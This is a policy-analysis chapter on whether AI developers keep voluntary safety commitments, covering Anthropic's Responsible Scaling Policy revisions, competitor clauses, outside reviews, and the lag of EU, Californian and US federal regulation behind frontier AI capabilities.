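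Business customers care about safety when they bear the risk themselves. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the House committees accept that this greatly reduces the danger of sending customers' data to China. An AI company can sell data protection as a feature, but preventing criminals from using its model against a stranger's hospital offers paying customers much less. The claim that "safety sells" is therefore most plausible for reliability and privacy, and least plausible for the dangers that prompt calls to delay a release.

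Employees may be a stronger influence, because a frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily work elsewhere. Several senior people in safety and ethics had left OpenAI before its pause in August 2026, and Freedman argued that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. This is an outsider's judgment and is hard to test, since people leave for many reasons. If it is right, a company that releases quickly could lose researchers even when its rivals are doing the same. That penalty would work like the fine in the two-company example and wouldn't depend on trust.

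OpenAI's pause also shows that a company can hold back without waiting for its closest rival. Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for others. But it covered only some of OpenAI's work, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping. One partial pause can't establish that other companies will hold back too, particularly given Anthropic's position.

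Insurers could give developers a financial reason to invest in safety by charging careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, but argues that frontier developers are neglecting the research needed to understand and prevent rare catastrophes. Insurance is well suited to frequent, moderate losses because insurers have enough data to set premiums and enough money to pay the claims. They have no such data for an unprecedented disaster, and if a policy caps the payout, the insurer has little reason to charge the developer for damage above the cap.

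## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

If restraint costs developers more than it earns them, they can be expected to keep the promises that cost little and abandon the expensive ones. The record since 2023 roughly fits that prediction, but it is hard to interpret. A company can fail to meet a promise it hasn't withdrawn, and outsiders will notice only if they can see what the company does. A company can also rewrite a promise before the promise requires anything expensive, a change that is visible to everyone but does not, strictly speaking, break the promise.

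### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

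Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen companies. They used the wording of the promises to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then checked these against what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

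The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. The researchers looked for cybersecurity measures to protect the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on all three, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have earned about eight of their fifteen possible points between them.

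Companies could score zero in this study because they did nothing, because they did the work without publishing anything about it, or because the researchers failed to find their documents, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publish. Secrecy is also easiest to defend for the security of model weights, where scores were lowest, because a detailed account of a company's protections could help a thief. The 17% score in that area measures what companies had shown the public, and their actual security may have been much better.

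Wang and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency, and that most could disclose more without harming their own interests. The method can also make companies look better than they are. A developer that describes its search for dangers gets the point even if the search was cursory, because the researchers had no way to check.

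Some companies scored zero on promises that hardly applied to them. The White House asked every signatory for the same things, although several largely do not develop models and had few model weights to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, each with at least 60%. Membership may encourage diligence, but these are also the large developers for whom the promises made most sense, and they have the staff to document what they do. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed any company's behaviour, because a company that had always tested its models earned the same credit as one that started testing in order to keep its word. The researchers propose a simple remedy, in which each signatory would publish a report after six months listing what it had done about each promise.

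### The Seoul deadline and the late safety reports

The main promise in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is much easier to check, because the twenty signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by a set date, the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the non-profit METR's list of these frameworks, had twelve entries in March 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Z.ai, 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

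Sixty percent of the companies met the deadline or came close to it, including xAI, whose document was still a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed, so at most nine frameworks could have resulted from the promise. Some of them probably did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, and it is hard to think of another reason for the timing.

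The companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. A year later, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, still put the total at twelve (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), though they may have used the same list, so their count may not be independent. No government or rival had a right to demand the missing frameworks, and a company that had already been embarrassed by being late had little further embarrassment to fear.

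Companies have also been late with reports on particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025, and published a first, short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. The disagreement was partly about the word "release". A company that releases a model in stages can choose which stage counts as the release, and if its duty to report begins at that stage, many people may already be using the model.

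xAI has a weaker excuse. It published its draft framework in February 2025, said that a final version would follow within three months, and took about six. In July it launched Grok 4, then its best model, without a safety report, and supplied one in August. The report appeared in the end, so a scorecard compiled in September would have recorded a promise kept. But outsiders need such a report most in the first weeks, when they are deciding whether to build on a model, or whether to object to it.

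Some lapses are known only because a company admitted them. In October 2024, after a year under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified test tasks, and in some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had also not designed its tests in one field to show that a model was as far below the danger threshold as the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, which seems plausible for the three-day delay.

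The company then changed the policy so that most of these lapses would no longer count. It extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal forecasts. Both changes were defensible, since staff had been rushing tests to meet the deadline and nobody could estimate the margin with confidence. Still, the episode shows how easily a company can rewrite a promise it hasn't kept when it sets the rules, judges its own compliance and makes the amendments. It also shows a weakness of scorecards based on public evidence, since a company that does not disclose its lapses will look better than one that does.

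Broader scorecards are weaker evidence of whether companies keep their promises, because a company can get a poor grade for not doing something it never promised to do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers on their general safety practices. Its highest grade in December 2025 was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The most thorough outside check of a specific promise in 2026 was METR's review of Anthropic, which tested the policy the company adopted that February.

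### What Anthropic promised before 2026

The earlier policy depended on Anthropic's promise to pause until its safeguards were adequate for its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed level 3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic could first use a substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model, and if the danger was theft, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until it had the required security in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

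Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception that few readers noticed because it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to act. From then on, the promise depended on what Anthropic's rivals did, although the company's summary of the policy did not make this clear.

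### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table sets out the main differences.

| Subject | Until February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that safeguards cannot make acceptable | Pause training or deployment | No general duty to pause; explain in a public report why the benefits justify the risk |
| Level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
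| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two |
| Plans for future safeguards | Levels with required protections, the highest left mostly undefined | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals that are not binding |
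| Regular reporting | Reports tied to tests of particular models | A "Risk Report" every three to six months, which also covers important internal models |
| Outside review | Advice from experts | Required if a report covers very capable models and the public version omits important information |

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in place but gave up promises about safeguards it had not yet built, above all the security needed to stop a state from stealing a model. A sceptic would predict this, because by February the company had already paid for its level 3 protections and knew it could afford them, while the next level would have been expensive and might have slowed its research.

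The timing of one deletion also invites suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower of the two thresholds for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic deleted the threshold. The deletion directly spared it little work, however. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a detailed written argument that it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. It had already chosen to publish a report of roughly that kind for Opus 4.6. The more demanding requirements applied at the higher threshold.

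One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its tests had become ambiguous. The company had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold and that the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also exist by the time such trials finish.

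Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would take on the dangers no company could handle alone, but policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in Washington. The remaining reason was that the highest safeguards were very hard for one company to provide. Anthropic said it could have solved this by defining the levels it had not yet defined loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

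In the introduction to its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes a collective action problem among competing developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore acting on a forecast, and did not claim that keeping the old promise had already weakened its competitive position.

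### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, but none of the amendments restored the duty to pause. In April it clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

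The most interesting version is 3.4, of 8 July, which allowed a Risk Report to describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It also narrowed the group of employees who see the unredacted report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, though the rest would still see a version with few redactions. It required the company to disclose publicly where it had made redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August and covered models as of 15 July, a week after the new rules took effect. The changes look like practical responses to the work of writing a long report about a fast-moving company, but Anthropic was changing rules that it had to follow itself, just before the first big test of the new reporting system.

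The July version also changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. A measure of progress that had been growing ninefold a year would have to grow 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The drawback is that a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without meeting the threshold.

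### Competitor clauses compared

Anthropic's old competitor clause allowed the company to do less if a rival was careless, but the clauses in the current version require it to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic has made three conditional commitments. First, if it has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until its protection is at least as good as theirs. Third, if a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay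 anything.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own clauses before Anthropic's rewrite. The table gives OpenAI's as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of its 2025 revisions.

| Developer | What rivals' conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | A rival is passing a threshold without equivalent protection |
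| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic must delay or strengthen its safeguards | It has a clear lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe |
| OpenAI | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | It confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival |
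| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind may not adopt some safeguards | Others in the field have not adopted similar ones |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted of those that let a company reduce its safeguards. The promise to announce a change matters most, because it lets outsiders object. The promise to remain more protective than the rival is weaker than it seems. If protection ran from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a reckless competitor released a similar model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. Its promise not to add meaningfully to overall risk would prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change does so. Google DeepMind keeps more discretion, since it treats some safeguards as recommendations to the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

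Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might no longer belong in that category, and the company would not need to invoke an exception.

Anthropic's new clauses avoid this downward pull, but they may never apply. In the two-company example, each developer held its model back only if it was confident enough that the other would. A promise to be careful once everyone else has been shown to be careful follows the same logic. If all developers made that promise and could inspect one another, each one's restraint could sustain the others'. Without inspection, each can wait indefinitely for the others to go first. Anthropic requires strong evidence about all its relevant competitors, so one secretive laboratory is enough to keep the obligation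 from applying.

The clause about a clear lead is also unlikely to apply. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's competitor clauses never oblige it to pause in the wide range of situations where it has no decisive lead and cannot vouch for its rivals. By Anthropic's own description, the industry was in such a situation throughout the year.

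### A broken promise or an honest one?

Critics of the rewrite believe it shows how little voluntary promises are worth. Anthropic had let people think that it would pause if it could not make its models safe, and it withdrew that promise before it had ever led to a pause. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company for this reason, and they agree that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the pause was binding. They add that a pause would have been a valuable signal, because a developer that gives up revenue over a model it believes is dangerous is harder to ignore than one that reports an unacceptably high risk and then justifies deployment anyway.

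Defenders reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked and would probably not have survived a real test. Williams and Freund, who came round to this view, consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the promise's footnote to continue, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, as it did. They prefer the last option. They also attribute a related argument to the company, that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences.

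The defence depends on the assumption that the stronger promise would have failed, which nobody can now test. A promise also puts pressure on the people who made it. Anthropic itself credits the old policy with forcing it to develop better filters for dangerous content in time for its level 3 models. It might never have built them if it had decided in advance that the target was unrealistic. Anthropic also had options besides a pause and a set of non-binding goals. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have kept these promises at little expense, whatever its rivals did.

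Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about Anthropic's policy update but became more positive, mainly because the Risk Reports and the Roadmap give more structured information than any other developer publishes. They still worry that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work, that it has not pushed for regulation as hard as its own reasoning implies, and that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their policies without offering anything in return. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their competitor clauses the year before, so they did not need Anthropic's example. Williams and Freund conclude that much will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy.

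### Has Anthropic kept the weaker promises?

Anthropic has mostly kept its promises so far. The August Risk Report arrived about six months after the first one, within the promised interval. By April the company had started the ambitious security research projects listed in its Roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined, and Anthropic itself judged that it did.

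Outside review has been more revealing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which was meant to give early warning. METR thus disagreed publicly with Anthropic on a question where the company had an interest in the answer.

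The public could see only part of the basis for that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the race itself creates it, but readers now have to trust METR's summary much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the cuts had affected them, which is a real improvement on relying on a company's word alone.

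Five days later Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November for the company's planned share offering, in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

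Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised that a model able to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress would need, at a minimum, protection against theft by hostile states. It had also promised to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. It is debatable whether this admission would have triggered those commitments in November, because the old thresholds concerned a model's actual abilities, not forecasts. Under the new policy, the threshold triggers research into stronger security, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. It also makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports, but it does not trigger a pause.

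Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November it announced that it would postpone the main training of its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. No accident or security breach had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

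Defenders of self-regulation can point out that Anthropic restrained itself without a rule forcing it to, as it had said it might, and that it did so when delay was costly. Critics can answer that Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough and when the six weeks are over. The restraint has also not become part of the company's policy, and on 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive describes the measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

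### How much of the change did competition cause?

Anthropic's three reasons for dropping its commitment to pause all depended on competition. Without rivals, pausing would only have taken time and delayed revenue. Ambiguous tests would still have been a nuisance, but the company could have assumed the worst and waited for the laboratory results. An unhelpful government would have made little difference, because the company could have followed its own rules. If some safeguards were impossible to build, it could have held back the models that needed them.

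If tests had given clear answers and Congress had required every American developer to stop at the same line, competition among those developers would not have made the promise so dangerous to keep, though foreign rivals would have remained a problem. Competition was therefore probably necessary for the change, and weak testing and government action made competitive pressure hard to resist. The change was also partly due to ambiguous evidence, independent of competition. Anthropic had real difficulty ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the lower research threshold, and in November METR's reviewers, who had no product to sell, found much of the evidence about the higher threshold open to several interpretations.

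This reconstruction relies largely on what Anthropic has written about itself, and a company with investors has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that also suits its business. Amodei argues that competition can also make companies act more responsibly. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he believes, Anthropic should have lost some recruits by dropping a well-known promise, and it must have thought that keeping the promise would hurt it more.

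The events of November suggest that competition affected what Anthropic was willing to promise more than what it did. The company postponed its next model even though its rivals were as close as ever. But rivals cannot plan around a pause they learn about only when it is announced. Unlike a discretionary decision, a firm promise can give them the confidence to hold back too.

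## Why does law arrive after the capability it is meant to govern?

Anthropic cited slow progress in government as one reason for dropping its promise to pause, and lawmakers have been slow. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the duties for frontier models until August 2026. California took almost two years to get from its first frontier bill to a law in force, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. Ordinary politics explains much of the delay, but it was also hard to regulate technologies in time before AI.

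### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described that difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government that wants to prevent a technology's harms has to know what they are and still be able to change the technology. When a technology is new, changing it is easy, but few people use it and nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018).

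Governments have often overcome the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, but regulators did catch up. They do this best when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits a known pollutant. They have more trouble with capabilities that are broad and hard to define. The article also warns that catching up late succeeds only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

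Frontier models fit both the easier and the harder description. A model that finds software flaws does a familiar kind of harm. Criminals were breaking into computers long before AI helped them, so lawmakers could have planned for such a model before Mythos Preview existed. But nobody in 2021 could have listed everything a general-purpose model would be able to do. The warning about irreversible damage applies most clearly to open weights.

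Collingridge's account also assumes that a technology matures only once. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, and each hosted model is easy to change or withdraw, so lawmakers get a new early stage with each one. But dependence on the industry builds up from one model to the next. As a small example, DoorDash estimated that replacing a single embedded model could take six months.

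The American legal scholar Gary Marchant is associated with a related idea, the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than law can. Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two call for different remedies. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would solve that problem but still not know what the next model will do. More research into a model's dangers would help with this uncertainty, which is Collingridge's problem, but would not make a divided legislature vote sooner.

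### Four delays

Regulatory lag is the time between when a capability appears and when an enforceable rule applies to it. In that time, someone has to notice the risk, lawmakers have to agree on a rule, the rule has to come into force, and an enforcer has to get the powers, staff and technical standards it needs. These steps can overlap, since a regulator can hire inspectors while companies prepare for a deadline. A government can also shorten one step by lengthening another, for example by agreeing quickly on vague duties and leaving the details to a standards body that takes years.

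The delay in noticing a capability is the hardest to put dates on, because the evidence is often ambiguous when the capability first appears. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure tends to lead to more fishing when nobody knows how large a catch a stock can bear. People can likewise interpret ambiguous tests of frontier models optimistically.

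The other three delays can be measured from official dates, and the two tables below give them in calendar months. The last column of each table counts the models that set a new record on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. These record-holders are a rough substitute for model generations, and some beat their predecessors by less than the index's margin of error.

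### The European Union, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI had by then been offering access to GPT-3 for ten months, but a model with no particular intended use did not fit the scheme. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's launch, national governments formally proposed to cover general-purpose AI. CSIS describes a scramble in 2023 to add rules for generative models, though many negotiators, especially those representing governments, were reluctant to impose duties on frontier developers.

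| Date | Step | Months since proposal | New record-holders since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 | – |
| December 2022 | Governments propose to cover general-purpose AI | 20 | Index starts in 2023 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | 32 | 1 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 | 4 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 52 | 5 |
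| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 64 | 8 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 80 | – |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products | 88 | – |

Seventeen models set records between the political agreement and the start of enforcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 in the last 12 months of that period, when developers already had duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

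The two final dates result from a postponement. The duties for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, were originally due to take effect in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies were worried about that date because they lacked adequate standards and guidelines. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and a text published by the Council of the EU gives this as a reason for changing the law. The Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament adopted it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

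The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Lawmakers therefore took eight months to postpone their own rules, and companies spent that time unsure which date to prepare for. The postponement did not extend to frontier developers. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that it expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

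### California, 2024 to 2026

California started later and moved faster, though its first bill failed.

| Date | Step | Months since first bill | New record-holders since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 | 0 | – |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes it | 7 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's experts publish their report | 16 | 4 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 19 | 1 |
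| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 23 | 3 |

Agreeing on a rule took 19 of the 23 months. SB 53 then took effect only four months after it was signed, whereas the EU allowed a year between the AI Act's entry into force and its first duties for general-purpose models. California could move quickly partly because large developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. An authority that mainly receives documents also needs less expertise than one that has to decide whether a model is safe. A stricter law would probably have needed more preparation time.

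### How much did the models change in that time?

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 when Wiener introduced SB 1047 to 155 when SB 53 took effect. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. Lawmakers can therefore fall further behind even if they work at the same speed, because a 23-month legislative process spans about 27 points of progress at the newer pace, compared with about 12 at the older one.

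Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, so the evidence does not rest on a single index, which could mislead.

Pretraining loss shows a sharper acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same body of its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

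This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast as before, because loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward it for good answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI therefore made considerable progress by other means during the slow years on the graph. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of data.

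The recent drop may also partly reflect OpenAI catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep trend may not continue. Epoch AI's 14 points a year is the safer figure for judging the lag, since it reflects what finished models can do.

### The stalemate in Congress

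Just Security reports that bills on frontier models, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, have repeatedly stalled in congressional committees. It blames partisanship, fear of losing the AI race to China, and disputes over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

Preemption makes it difficult to agree on a federal law. Opponents of the state laws want a light federal law to replace them, while supporters of stricter rules won't give up California's law for a federal one that requires less. If both sides prefer the status quo to the other's bill, Congress passes neither, even if a majority would like some federal rule.

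So far, US federal law has lagged behind AI capability. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, then dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state laws. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by late September Congress was still at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation.

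Duball also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who told reporters in September 2026 that the principles and legislative proposals a House task force on AI had set out in December 2024 had been "rendered obsolete". Johnson cited technological progress and an "elusive" consensus.

Of Johnson's two reasons, only progress can make a proposal out of date, since a lack of consensus is a political obstacle. Progress can overtake a proposal about a particular capability, but it has much less effect on one about who should receive accident reports or who should protect employees who speak up. If legislators start again whenever models improve, they will never finish, because at the current pace models improve noticeably in the time it takes to write a report. A more sympathetic reading is that Johnson was admitting that Congress should not legislate on old evidence. That would be a reason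 to commission a new report with a deadline, or to write a law that does not depend on what models can do this year.

### Rules that disappear

A government can act sooner if it doesn't wait for a legislature to agree. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, 11 months after the launch of ChatGPT. It required companies to report on their largest training runs and share their safety measures with the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

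The order could be issued and cancelled quickly because each step needed only one person's signature. The executive actions of 2026 can be cancelled just as quickly. A company that expects an order to be cancelled after the next election has less reason to build expensive compliance systems, so a fast rule may change companies' behavior less than a slow one they expect to last.

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations survives in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which a president cannot revoke by signature.

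### When waiting helps

Delay sometimes produces a better law. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 draft within a year, the AI Act would have contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers would have had to reopen it almost immediately. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, probably in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. CSIS points out that this version might have missed small, powerful models made by some other technique. Legislators had time to remove the reference to distillation before the law was final.

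California's experience is less encouraging, because a year of study did not produce a better way to decide which models to regulate. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and replaced SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. SB 53 did improve on SB 1047 in other ways, for instance by covering the risk that people lose control of a model.

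A fixed computing threshold catches models that nobody considers dangerous as developers use more computing power, and it can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Grok 4 scored highest of the three on Epoch AI's index, but about 15 points lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, which is not on the list.

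These are outside estimates, and newer models may have passed the threshold without Epoch AI being able to tell. Anthropic has no model on the list but still wrote a compliance framework for such laws. But efficiency gains have clearly weakened the link between computing power and ability. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 142 in April 2026, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so Gemma 4 would have needed about 540 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, many times more than the largest training sets developers had disclosed by 2025.

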